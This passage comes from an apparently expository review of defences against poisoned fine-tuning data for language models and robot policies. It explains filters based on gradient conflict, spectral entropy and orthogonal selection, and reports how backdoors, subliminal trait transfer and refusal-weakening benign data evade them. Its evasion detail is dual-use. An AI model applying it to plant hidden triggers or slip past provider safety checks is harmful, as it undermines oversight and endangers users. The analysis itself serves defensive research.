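The provider first fine-tunes on all the uploaded data and tests the model's safety. It scores and filters the examples only if the model fails, so an honest customer whose model passes keeps all their training data. After filtering, the provider trains and tests again, and adjusts the threshold if necessary.

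The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples from one of three sources. The first source contains direct answers, which pair harmful questions with compliant responses. The second contains red-team dialogues, which are toxic but less instructive. The third contains identity-shift examples, which make no openly harmful requests but teach the model to be obedient. Hu and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

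| Defence | Direct answers | Red-team dialogues | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| Llama Guard, used to filter the text | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

The identity-shift result is the best argument for using gradients here, because a text-only filter missed much of the danger. Summaries were about as good with GradShield as with plain fine-tuning. GradShield also held the attack success rate to 7% when every harmful answer began with "I can help with this", so the score measures more than the first word.

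With 1,000 examples in total, one round of filtering was enough at poison rates of 10% and 30%. At 50%, the attack success rate was 26% after one round and 1% after two. At 90%, it was still 25% after two rounds.

Hu and colleagues estimate that scoring takes about as much compute as one pass over the data, or 25% of a four-pass run. A contaminated upload also needs at least one more fine-tuning run after the initial one, which takes considerably more compute than the scoring.

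GradShield excludes backdoors from its claims because its test prompts lack the trigger. A backdoored model therefore passes the first safety test, and the method never computes a score.

### Looking for unusual gradients

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter for backdoors that needs no harmful examples, refusals or other reference data. The filter examines the shape of each example's gradient at the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token.

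Any matrix can be broken down into a set of perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. GradSentry takes the 16 largest singular values σ₁ to σ₁₆ from part of the gradient matrix, divides each by their total to get shares pⱼ, and computes the normalised spectral entropy:

H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The result is 0 when one direction accounts for everything and 1 when all 16 are equally strong.

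With only four singular values, the divisor is log 4. If the values are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the normalized entropy is 0.708 / 1.386 = 0.51. If they are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the normalized entropy is 1.280 / 1.386 = 0.92. With a threshold of 0.7, GradSentry would keep the first training example and remove the second.

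GradSentry detects gradients with unusual singular values, whatever direction they push the model in, so it does not measure conflict. Reversing the sign of every entry in a gradient leaves its singular values unchanged, so an example that trains the model to refuse gets the same score as one with exactly the opposite gradient.

Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to have high entropy because each one trains the model on both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. GradSentry plots the distribution of entropy scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between a low-entropy group and a high-entropy group. If it can't find two groups, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

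They tested four kinds of trigger on Llama-2-7B with a poison rate of 10%. BadNets inserts rare tokens, AddSent inserts a fixed sentence, CBA puts different words in different parts of the prompt, and StyleBkd rewrites the prompt in the style of the Bible. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of trigger and dataset, and the attack success rate after training was 0% each time. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The last column gives the share of examples that GradSentry flagged when the dataset had no poison.

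| Dataset | BadNets | AddSent | CBA | StyleBkd | Flagged with no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 71.5 | 73.4 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 0.06% |
| NQ | 97.6 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 0.58% |

GradSentry caught every poisoned example, so its low F1 scores on WebQA come entirely from false alarms. The scores imply that only 54% to 58% of the flagged rows were poisoned. Clean and poisoned examples overlapped more in that dataset.

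Zhao and colleagues varied the poison rate from 1% to 90%, and the filter still found every poisoned example. Its average F1 was 82.4% at rates of 5% or less and 98.8% at rates above 50%. Two filters that group similar examples into clusters fell to 50% or less at the high rates, where most examples are poisoned and the clean ones look like exceptions.

Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so 100,000 examples would take between 33 and 83 minutes. Gradients from late layers worked nearly as well as those from the output layer, but none of the LoRA adapter matrices that Zhao and colleagues tested gave an F1 above 28% with the automatic threshold. A defender who records only adapter gradients, as is usual when measuring conflict, would therefore need an extra calculation to filter examples this way.

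The choice of trigger made almost no difference to the results within each dataset, perhaps because all four attacks teach the model the same response, an invitation to click a malicious link after the normal answer. At the output layer, each response token adds to the gradient the product of the model's prediction error and its internal state. A single badly predicted token therefore produces one strong gradient direction, while an unexpected phrase can produce several, so GradSentry may partly be measuring how many tokens the model predicts badly.

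If so, the filter would have more trouble with the backdoor that replaces Lima with Quito, because only a word or two of the response is wrong. A harmless customer who wants an unusual sentence at the end of every answer might also set off the filter. Zhao and colleagues tried diluting the poisoned gradients with ordinary text, and the filter still caught everything, but they kept the malicious link. Tests with short or varied target responses would show how much the result depends on that link.

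An earlier detector by Yuan and colleagues, published at ICLR 2025, uses activation gradients, which measure how the loss on an example changes with a layer's outputs rather than with the weights. Zhao and colleagues note that it was built for image classification. A classifier assigns each example one label from a fixed list, so a detector can look for unusual gradients among examples with the same label. A language model's answers don't come from such a list, so the method would need a new way to decide which examples to compare.

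### Keeping examples with perpendicular gradients

SafeGrad computes a reference gradient at every training step, which takes a lot of computation. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing examples whose gradients would need little projection. The goal is to teach a model medicine, law or finance without damaging its general abilities.

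Their reference gradient comes from 300 to 500 examples of mathematics, factual questions and general instructions. Each candidate gets the score

1 − |cos(g, g_ref)|,

which is 1 for a perpendicular gradient and 0 for one that points in the same or the opposite direction. A small model computes the gradients, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning uses them to decide which clusters of examples the large model should train on. The method also mixes in general examples that conflict with the new material, to repair damage as training proceeds. The large model then trains with an ordinary optimiser and no projection.

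The next table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-8B, with selection limited to 10% of the specialist data.

| Training data | Specialist tasks | General tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All specialist data | 66.0 | 60.3 |
| Random 10% | 51.9 | 69.1 |
| Selected 10% | 62.1 | 72.1 |

Selection recovered most of the specialist accuracy and damaged general ability much less. Using the small model added 8% to the compute. Computing the gradients on the 8-billion-parameter model itself added 1,400% and improved accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Reddy and colleagues also succeeded with a small model's gradients, but in their work on insecure code they found that gradient matches don't always carry over from one model to another.

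It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the perpendicular gradients. When Zhang and colleagues removed the general examples from the mixture, they reported average general accuracy as 71.2% in their results table but 53.0% in their text. Selection provides most of the benefit by itself if the table is correct, but fails without the general examples if the text is correct. The main comparisons also don't include a projection method, so they establish that selection takes less compute than projection but not that it works as well.

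A defender would want to change the score, because the absolute value penalises an example that strongly supports the trusted behaviour as much as one that strongly opposes it. Projection leaves supporting gradients unchanged, so removing only examples with a clearly negative cosine would be a closer substitute for it. The threshold would also have to be precise, because Yi and colleagues measured cosines of −0.16 for wholly harmful data and 0.02 for clean data, which give scores of 0.84 and 0.98.

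Zhang and colleagues did not test poisoned data or refusals. Their rule would favour poisoned examples whose gradients are perpendicular to the reference. Guo and colleagues found low-conflict examples that weakened refusals, which suggests that this is a real weakness.

### False alarms when poison is rare

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 10 are poisoned. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It therefore flags 9 poisoned examples and about 50 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged examples are poisoned, even though both error rates sound low.

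Deleting all 59 examples leaves about 941, one of them poisoned, and removes 5% of the customer's clean data. This tradeoff is often worthwhile. On WebQA, GradSentry deleted 8% to 10% of the clean rows, and the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.3.

But false alarms aren't spread evenly across a dataset. SimpleLoRIF removed 8% of one set of maths problems and 19% of another. If the 50 clean rows are a customer's only examples of how to answer questions about dangerous chemicals, deleting them could remove the behaviour the customer was paying for.

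Reviewing the flagged rows avoids this but takes time. At two minutes each, 59 rows take about two hours, or 13 minutes for each poisoned row found. If the dataset instead has 100,000 examples and 100 are poisoned, the same filter flags 90 poisoned rows and 4,995 clean ones. Reviewing them takes about 170 hours, and fewer than 2% are poisoned.

A reviewer also has to recognise the poison. The malicious link in the GradSentry tests would be easy to spot, and a search for repeated phrases might find it without using gradients. The lists and maths problems that He and colleagues selected look harmless, so a reviewer would probably approve them.

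When poison is rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than a few extra points of detection. In the dataset of 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned, a filter can flag no more than 0.9% of the clean examples if half of its alarms are to be correct. GradSentry met that standard on three of its four datasets. On WebQA it flagged 10.6% of clean examples, a rate that would produce about 105 false alarms in the dataset of 1,000.

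SimpleLoRIF's results on insecure code look weaker when converted the same way. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.865 means catching about 47% of the insecure examples at a 5% false-alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.604 means catching about 10%.

A defender can reduce false alarms by flagging only the rows that two filters both flag. If the second filter has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 8 poisoned rows and 2 or 3 clean ones remain flagged in the dataset of 1,000, so 77% of the flagged rows are poisoned. The number of poisoned rows missed rises from one to about two. Two scores computed from the same gradients will probably share some errors, so the gain should be larger when one filter uses gradients and the other uses the text.

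Whether the defence works depends mainly on how many poisoned examples the filter misses. One or two are unlikely to matter, but if an attacker plants 1,000 in a large dataset, a filter that catches 90% of them leaves 100, which is enough for the German-switching backdoor.

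## Poison that does not oppose the task or safety gradient

SafeGrad changes an update only when the user gradient and the reference gradient have a negative inner product. This requires the two objectives to pull some of the same parameters in opposite directions. Harmful training can avoid this by changing parameters that training on the trusted data wouldn't change, or by moving shared parameters in ways that don't yet affect the trusted loss.

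### A weight the clean data never uses

Suppose a model gives each input the score

s = w·x + b·t,

where x is a list of ordinary features, such as the words in a film review, and w holds their weights. The trigger feature t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With the loss ½(s − y)², the gradient with respect to (w, b) is (s − y)·(x, t). Clean data never contains the trigger, so the entry for b is zero for every clean example. It is also zero in any average of clean examples, at any point in training, however heavily the defender weights the clean data.

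Projection subtracts a multiple of the reference gradient from the poison gradient, so it can't change the entry for b either. In the two-parameter model from the first section, where the trusted gradient was (0.5, 0), projection changes the triggered example's gradient from (−0.5, −0.5) to (0, −0.5). It detects and removes a real conflict but doesn't change the entry for b, which builds the backdoor.

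Something similar happens inside a neural network. Each token's contribution to a weight matrix's gradient is the product of the layer's input x and an output slope δ, so the inner product of two such contributions is

(x·x′)(δ·δ′).

If the trigger adds a component to the layer's input that is perpendicular to every input from clean data, that component adds nothing to the inner product of the gradients, whatever the attacker's target answer is. Real triggers probably overlap somewhat with clean inputs, so this blind spot is usually partial. It is complete for a rare trigger token's input embedding if the model doesn't share its embedding table with the output layer, because text without the token produces no gradient for that embedding.

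In the extreme case, the clean and poison objectives use entirely separate parameters. Suppose the clean loss is ½a² and the poison loss is ½b², with both parameters starting at 1. The initial gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their inner product is zero, and it stays zero throughout training. With a step size of 0.1, each parameter shrinks by a tenth on every step, so after 22 steps the poison loss is about 1% of its initial value. The sign test never flags the poison, and the model learns it as fast as it would with no defence.

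*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses perpendicular updates for a different purpose, to stop safety training from damaging a model's general abilities. Under the paper's first-order approximation, an update preserves an ability if the update's inner product with that ability's reference gradient is zero. This condition protects only abilities that have a reference gradient, and it does not limit what else the model learns.

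Yi and colleagues found that gradients from harmless data can be nearly perpendicular too, so a defender can't identify this kind of poison by flagging perpendicular gradients.

Gradients from poisoned data can also align with those of the clean task. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can deliberately increase this alignment. Even an ordinary rare-word backdoor that wasn't designed to align had a cosine of 0.20 with the clean film-review task. The paper computes gradients with respect to the final layer's activations rather than the weights, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those of Yi and colleagues. Still, a test for negative cosines would have missed this backdoor. Further training on clean reviews reduced its attack success rate from 100% to 70%, so a positive cosine at one point in training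 doesn't guarantee that the clean task will preserve a backdoor.

### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

The best-controlled evidence that doesn't involve backdoors is the low-conflict experiment by Guo and colleagues, described earlier. They ran it on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the original, one trained on 256 extra safety examples, and one trained on about 10,000. Each run used 100 Alpaca examples, either chosen at random or ranked least conflicting by one of two gradient-based methods.

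In the first ranking, "least conflicting" means least similar to harmful training, which isn't the same as least opposed to refusals. The second ranking came from an earlier paper on harmless outliers that damage safety. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, with a language model judging the answers.

| Starting model | Before training | Least conflicting, first ranking | Least conflicting, second ranking | Random |
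|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Every low-conflict set left the model complying with more than half of the harmful requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. The table supports this, but they go further in their introduction and describe the damage from low-conflict and random examples as comparable. With the first ranking, avoiding conflict prevented about a third of the increase in attack success on two models and 14% of it on the other. Guo and colleagues averaged over only two random seeds, and their figures for random examples differ by up to four points between tables, so I wouldn't read much into the smaller gaps.

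The training damaged much more than refusals. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original model's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 random examples. Damage that broad fits the second-order explanation raised earlier. A LoRA adapter trained on 100 random examples kept MMLU accuracy at 68.2%, but it protected refusals less well on the two models with extra safety training, where attack success rates were 24.5% and 11.0%, than on the original. With 5,000 examples, the rates on the three models were 44.8%, 58.8% and 31.2%, so an adapter postpones much of the damage but doesn't prevent it. Guo and colleagues didn't repeat the low-conflict selection with adapters, the experiment that would be most useful to a fine-tuning provider.

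### Gradients that begin perpendicular and then turn

A gradient computed before training may also be out of date by the time the damage happens. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how an update that starts perpendicular to the directions controlling safety can bend towards them.

Let u control refusals and v control the customer's task, as in the earlier SafeGrad example, with an alignment loss of ½u² and both parameters starting at 0. This time, let the customer's loss be −v − cuv, where c is a positive number that links the two parameters. The customer's gradient is

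(−cv, −1 − cu),

which starts at (0, −1) and so has no effect on refusals. But as training raises v, the first entry becomes negative and training begins to raise u as well. If t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, then early in training v is about t, u is about ½ct², and the alignment loss is about c²t⁴/8. Training for twice as long therefore does 16 times as much damage.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law, which gives a lower bound on the damage during an initial period. The proof assumes that the model starts at the optimum of its safety objective and follows a continuous form of gradient descent, and that the customer's loss has the right kind of curvature, represented here by c. They call the damage inevitable under these conditions, but they didn't measure that curvature in a language model because that would take too much computation.

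Springer and colleagues also argue that defences based on first-order gradients can't detect or stop this drift. That is true of a filter that scores examples once, on the original model. But in the two-parameter example, a defence that recomputes both gradients would detect the conflict on the third step. With c at 1 and a step size of 0.1, u is still 0 after the first step and reaches 0.01 after the second, so the alignment gradient is no longer zero and opposes the customer's gradient. Springer and colleagues make an exception for projections that the defender keeps updating. SafeGrad recomputes its reference at every step, so their argument applies better to one-time filters than to SafeGrad.

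### Harmless text and a change in behaviour

The type of training can matter as much as the text. The preference-training attack in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* had a cosine of −0.135 with refusals, compared with 0.009 for the supervised attack, so a test for negative cosines would catch only the preference-training attack. The supervised data came from an earlier attack that altered harmless answers, so it isn't quite what an ordinary customer would submit. That attack was also much less effective, so its near-zero cosine partly reflects a weaker push against refusals.

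The preference-training result also shows that a conflict test can detect a problem that reading the data misses. When five language models checked the harmless examples for signs of malicious intent, four flagged none and the fifth flagged 8%, yet the gradient clearly opposed refusals. But an honest customer could produce the same gradient. In a separate experiment, preference training meant to stop Llama-3.1-8B from refusing safe questions reduced those refusals from 8.8% to 0.4%, but raised the attack success rate from 11.3% to 87.3%. A provider would be right to stop this run, though the alarm wouldn't prove that the customer was an attacker.

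In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning on harmless instructions that the original model tends to refuse, paired with harmless answers. Training on these examples teaches the model to answer instead of refusing, and this change can spread to harmful requests. They trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples and had a language model rate the answers to harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table gives the average ratings on AdvBench after 300 steps and the share of training examples that Llama Guard marked as harmful.

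| Training data | Marked harmful | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless instructions | 0.6% | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Harmless instructions the model tends to refuse | 0.0% | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful examples | 100% | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The harmless examples did far less damage than openly harmful ones, but they all passed the content check. The damage would also be easy to overlook in normal use, because the Llama-3.1-8B model refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions after training, compared with 3.0% before.

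This kind of damage needs far more data than a simple backdoor. In a dataset of 1,000 examples for the 3-billion-parameter model, replacing half of the ordinary instructions with poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 15%. Replacing 70% raised the rate to 30%, and replacing all of them raised it to 94%. Any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, so these rates overstate the harm.

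A low share of these examples isn't necessarily safe, though. When Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 and added 2,000 dialogue summaries, so that the examples made up only a third of the data, the attack success rate was 96%. With 2,000 maths problems instead of the summaries, it was 56%. The number of distinct examples may matter more than their share, as it did for the backdoors in the first section, or ordinary instructions may protect refusals better than summaries and maths do.

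They didn't measure whether these examples conflict with a refusal gradient, but I expect some conflict. Training a model to answer a question it was about to refuse lowers the probability of opening with a refusal, while a reference gradient based on refusals of harmful requests raises it. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on a content filter, but weaker evidence against a gradient test.

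It is also unclear whether the change from refusing to answering causes the damage. To test this, Wang and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the answers with refusals. The attack success rate fell to 0%, as they had predicted. But the model trained on one fixed refusal also refused every ordinary instruction, and one trained on 154 different refusals still refused 66.5% of them. They report the test as inconclusive, because a model that refuses everything will look safe whatever caused the original damage.

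### Traits carried by unrelated data

Training data can pass on a trait without mentioning it. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes text unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the text picks it up. The hidden German preference in the first section is an example, and it was passed on through lists of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues (2025), who discovered the effect, also proved a theorem about it. The theorem concerns a student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher, or very near them, and takes a single training step (Kitkana and Arora, 2026, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*).

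The argument is short when the student minimises squared error. Let both models start at θ₀, and let the teacher then move a small distance δ while learning the trait. Let J be the matrix of slopes that relates a small change in the parameters to the resulting change in the outputs that the student will copy. The teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Jδ. The student's first step towards those outputs is

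Δ = ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with the teacher's movement is

⟨Δ, δ⟩ = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's movement leaves the copied outputs unchanged to first order. The inputs don't have to be relevant to the trait, because the argument holds for any J. If the teacher learned the trait by taking a gradient step on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too.

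The student's update therefore agrees with the trait, and it may also agree with the trusted objective, even if the teacher's movement damaged that objective. Suppose the teacher moved by (1, 1), the trusted gradient is (−1, 2), and the copied outputs depend only on the first parameter. The teacher's movement raises the trusted loss by 1 to first order. The student's step points along (1, 0), which lowers the trusted loss, so a conflict test detects no conflict even though the student has started to move toward the teacher.

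*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result near the shared starting point, so it doesn't cover a whole training run. A teacher that moves further from that point gives the student a stronger signal at first, but over many steps the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's movement.

Kitkana and Arora measured what happens over a full training run with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise alone. Over 100 runs, the student classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

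The cosine between the student's gradient and the gradient for classifying digits averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78% of steps. If the cosines are normally distributed, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a defender could learn almost nothing from a single step. The average over the run's roughly 295 steps would be clearly above zero, but a defender could measure it only if they already had the gradient for the hidden trait.

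This agreement caused the transfer even though it was small. Kitkana and Arora reversed the usual projection, removing the part of the student's gradient that agreed with the digit gradient whenever their inner product was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student learned the three extra outputs just as well as before. They estimated the digit gradient from a single batch of labelled images, so a rough reference was enough. The result also suggests that projection can matter at the small cosines Yi and colleagues measured, although a network with about 270,000 parameters may be a poor guide to a language model.

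A less targeted defence had little effect. It penalised the student for moving the three extra outputs away from their original values, then gradually removed the penalty, and accuracy was still 49.0%. The penalty resembles SafeGrad's frozen-model loss, but this experiment doesn't test that loss directly, because SafeGrad keeps its penalty throughout training and applies it to separate safety prompts.

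### How the trait reaches a language model

In many language-model experiments, the teacher gets its trait from an instruction such as "You love cats" rather than from training. Its parameters are identical to the student's, so the theorem, which needs a movement δ, doesn't apply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. The instruction acts much like adding one fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations, and training on the teacher's number lists makes the student add a similar vector to its own activations.

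They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, training rank-8 adapters on 10,000 lists. As training progressed, the change in the student's activations aligned closely with the teacher's vector, while the cosine for students trained on ordinary lists stayed at about 0.1. Undoing the student's change along its learned direction removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. When they removed the vector from the teacher before it wrote the lists, the trait barely transferred.

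The trait transferred under Adam but not under plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues traced the difference to a small fraction of adapter parameters with very large gradients. These dominate a plain gradient step and mask the small, consistent push towards the trait, whereas Adam scales them down. The same parameters would presumably dominate a cosine computed on raw gradients. A defender looking for a hidden trait should therefore apply Adam's scaling before taking the inner product, or the measurement may miss what the model is learning.

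Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student are the same model. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector most reliably helped a model predict trait-influenced text when the model had written that text itself, and that vectors from OLMo worsened OLMo's predictions of Qwen's number lists. A provider who knows which model wrote the training data could therefore fine-tune an unrelated model instead. This should block much of the hidden transfer without comparing gradients, but it would not stop poison that a different model can learn from the text itself.

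### Aiming the reference gradient

A defender can sometimes restore the missing signal by choosing a reference that depends on the hidden behaviour. In the linear model, one trusted example containing the trigger and the correct answer has a nonzero gradient on b, and that gradient opposes the poison. Kitkana and Arora's projection worked for the same reason. Both methods require the defender to know what the attacker is trying to teach the model.

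A defender who knows the harmful behaviour but not the trigger can recover only part of the signal. In the two-parameter model, an untriggered harmful answer has the gradient (−0.5, 0), whose cosine with the triggered example's gradient is 0.71. The defender could use this similarity to flag the triggered example, much as the score of He and colleagues flags examples that resemble harmful answers. But projecting away the component along the untriggered gradient would again leave the trigger weight free to grow.

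Even the right reference works best early in training, before the poisoned examples' gradients shrink, and it covers only behaviours the defender has thought of.

### Measuring smaller parts of the model

Testing each module separately, as Cai and colleagues did, can reveal conflicts that cancel out in the total, but it doesn't help when the signal is zero in every module. In the linear model, the clean gradient on the trigger weight is zero even if the defender examines that weight alone.

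Springer and colleagues tried a module-level measure that doesn't depend on the sign of the inner product. Their overlap score is

ΔwᵀFΔw,

where Δw is the change that fine-tuning made to a module's weights, and F measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each direction of change. A perpendicular first step can still lead to a high score if later steps bend towards sensitive directions. They compute the score after random projection to 4,096 numbers per module, because the full matrix F would be far too large.

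Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets. When they trained every parameter, the score was higher for openly harmful data and for bad medical and financial advice than for random maths problems, random instructions and dialogue summaries. It did not separate one dangerous dataset, the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients best matched harmful data, from the harmless ones. When they trained LoRA adapters instead, the score no longer clearly tracked harmfulness. They present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but it requires the weight change from a completed run, so it can't be used to screen an upload before training.

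Wang and colleagues looked at even smaller parts, comparing the weight changes produced by their harmless but refusal-prone examples with those produced by the same examples with the original instructions. The cosine between the two sets of changes was 0.62 over all the matrices they examined, but −0.06 over the 5% of entries where the two differed most. On those entries, the cosine with openly harmful training was 0.13 for the refusal-prone data and 0.04 for the ordinary data, compared with 0.14 and 0.11 over all the matrices.

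Most of this could come from how the entries were chosen. If the entries of both updates follow bell curves with equal spread, keeping the 5% with the largest differences would by itself lower a cosine of 0.62 to about −0.13, and would change the 0.14 and 0.11 to about 0.15 and 0.03. That is close to the reported results, so the selection seems to magnify a slight existing difference rather than uncover a hidden conflict. The defender would also need the original instructions to choose the same entries, and an attacker wouldn't supply them.

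### Testing the finished model

Testing a model's behaviour after training does not need a gradient signal. In all of the experiments on harmless data, testing with harmful prompts revealed the lost refusals, whether or not the gradients had conflicted. A provider who finds this damage may also be able to repair it with few safety examples. Guo and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 0% with ten safety examples after training on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones.

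The repaired model also needs a test for excessive refusal, because the general benchmarks Guo and colleagues used don't directly measure how often a model refuses ordinary users. They found that the repair left scores on those benchmarks mostly stable, although one fell by more than ten points in one setting.

Behavioural tests have the same weakness as trusted gradients when the trigger is unknown. When t = 0, the linear model's score does not depend on b, so untriggered prompts cannot reveal the backdoor, however many are used. There is also little reason to think that training on ten refusals of ordinary harmful requests would remove it, because those examples have no gradient on b either.

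Hidden traits are a little easier to look for, because they don't need a trigger. Blank and colleagues used only the training prompts, the original model and the fine-tuned student to compute the average change in activations. Adding that change to the original model's activations reproduced the trait. A defender could do the same without knowing the trait in advance, but would still have to ask a question that brings it out, such as one about animals if the trait is a love of cats.

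## Gradient conflict in poisoned robot policies

Poisoned robot policies can show much stronger gradient conflict than poisoned language models. The most negative cosine Yi and colleagues measured was −0.16, for entirely harmful data, whereas *ATAAT* reports cosines of around −0.4 for a robot backdoor. But the most successful attacks on robots produced little or no conflict on average, so a defender can't rely on the stronger signal.

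### Similar images, different actions

Clean and poisoned demonstrations can look almost identical. If the trigger is a mug at the edge of the table, it changes only a small part of the camera image, but the arm moves to a different place than in the clean recording. Until the policy learns to respond to the mug, a training update that brings its action closer to one recording often takes it further from the other.

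The expression (x·x′)(δ·δ′) from the previous section shows when this produces a conflict. The layer inputs x and x′ are nearly the same for both images, so x·x′ is positive and the sign depends on the output slopes. Suppose the policy minimises squared error and predicts the action m for both images, while the clean recording shows the action a and the poisoned one shows a′. At the output layer, the gradients conflict when

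(m − a)·(m − a′) < 0,

which is true exactly when m lies inside the sphere whose diameter runs from a to a′. With a single joint, for example, the clean target might be 1 and the poisoned target −1. A prediction of 3 is too high for both, so the gradients agree. A prediction of 0 lies between the targets, so the gradients conflict.

This can also happen with discrete actions. OpenVLA-7B, the open robot policy that *ATAAT* tested, divides movements into discrete steps and predicts them as tokens. If it spread its probability evenly over many tokens, the output gradients for two different target tokens would be almost perpendicular. Once it gives the clean token a probability near 1 and spreads the rest thinly over the other tokens, the cosine between those gradients is about −0.71. With both continuous and discrete actions, conflict should grow as the policy learns the normal task.

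It isn't inevitable, however, because the policy can also learn the poison through features that only the trigger activates.

### Two success rates on LIBERO

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Among its suites of ten tasks, LIBERO-Spatial varies the positions of objects, LIBERO-Object varies the objects, and LIBERO-Goal varies what the robot should do with them. The tasks in LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, take more steps.

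The normal-task success rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the robot carries out its instruction. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which it completes the attacker's task instead. For example, in a demonstration from *TMT* (2026), a robot told to put a carrot in a pot normally did so, but when an eggplant was on the table, it picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace.

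A triggered robot can also fail at both the instructed task and the attacker's. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, which studies attacks at a 1% poison rate, tested an earlier attack called GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts continuous actions. On LIBERO-Spatial, GoBA had an attack success rate of only 7.6%, but the robot failed its instructed task in 93.6% of triggered trials. An unpoisoned policy failed in 5.6% of trials with the same object present. Under GoBA, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object, then usually failed at a later stage, such as releasing it or placing it stably.

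An attacker who only wants to stop the robot may need very little poison. In the Lego experiment, Bühler and Schutera also trained a policy with one poisoned recording added to the 320 clean ones. It succeeded in 6.7% of trials with the trigger word, compared with 27.8% for the unpoisoned policy. They didn't measure gradients, so it isn't clear whether the poison conflicted with the normal task.

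### Two direct measurements

*ATAAT* tracked the cosine between clean and backdoor gradients while training LoRA adapters on OpenVLA-7B. It compared its own attack with an adapted version of BadVLA, which was designed for an attacker who controls the training process. With the adapted BadVLA, the cosine fell quickly at the start of training and settled at about −0.4 after 400 steps, varying between −0.2 and −0.5. This fits the expectation that conflict grows as the policy learns the normal task. With the paper's own attack, the cosine stayed near zero.

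Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison on OpenVLA-OFT, with 495 clean and five poisoned demonstrations. Under ordinary training, where both kinds of data update one shared adapter, 68% of their measurements showed a conflict, compared with 38% for their own attack. The table also gives the average cosines as angles, along with success rates from LIBERO-Spatial.

| Training | Poison rate | Cosine | Angle | Attack success rate | Normal-task success rate |
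|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted BadVLA, in *ATAAT* | 5% | about −0.4 | 114° | 13.1% | 17.5% |
| The paper's own attack, in *ATAAT* | 5% | about 0 | 90° | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| Shared training, by Huang and colleagues | 1% | −0.103 | 96° | 68.8% | 89.2% |
| Their own attack, by Huang and colleagues | 1% | +0.091 | 85° | 86.4% | 95.2% |

In both papers, the attack with less conflict worked better. The difference was much smaller in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where shared training still produced a fairly successful backdoor. Their shared-training run used the same improved trigger as their full attack. They don't make clear whether the run in which they measured conflict also used it, so the −0.103 and the 68.8% may come from runs with different triggers.

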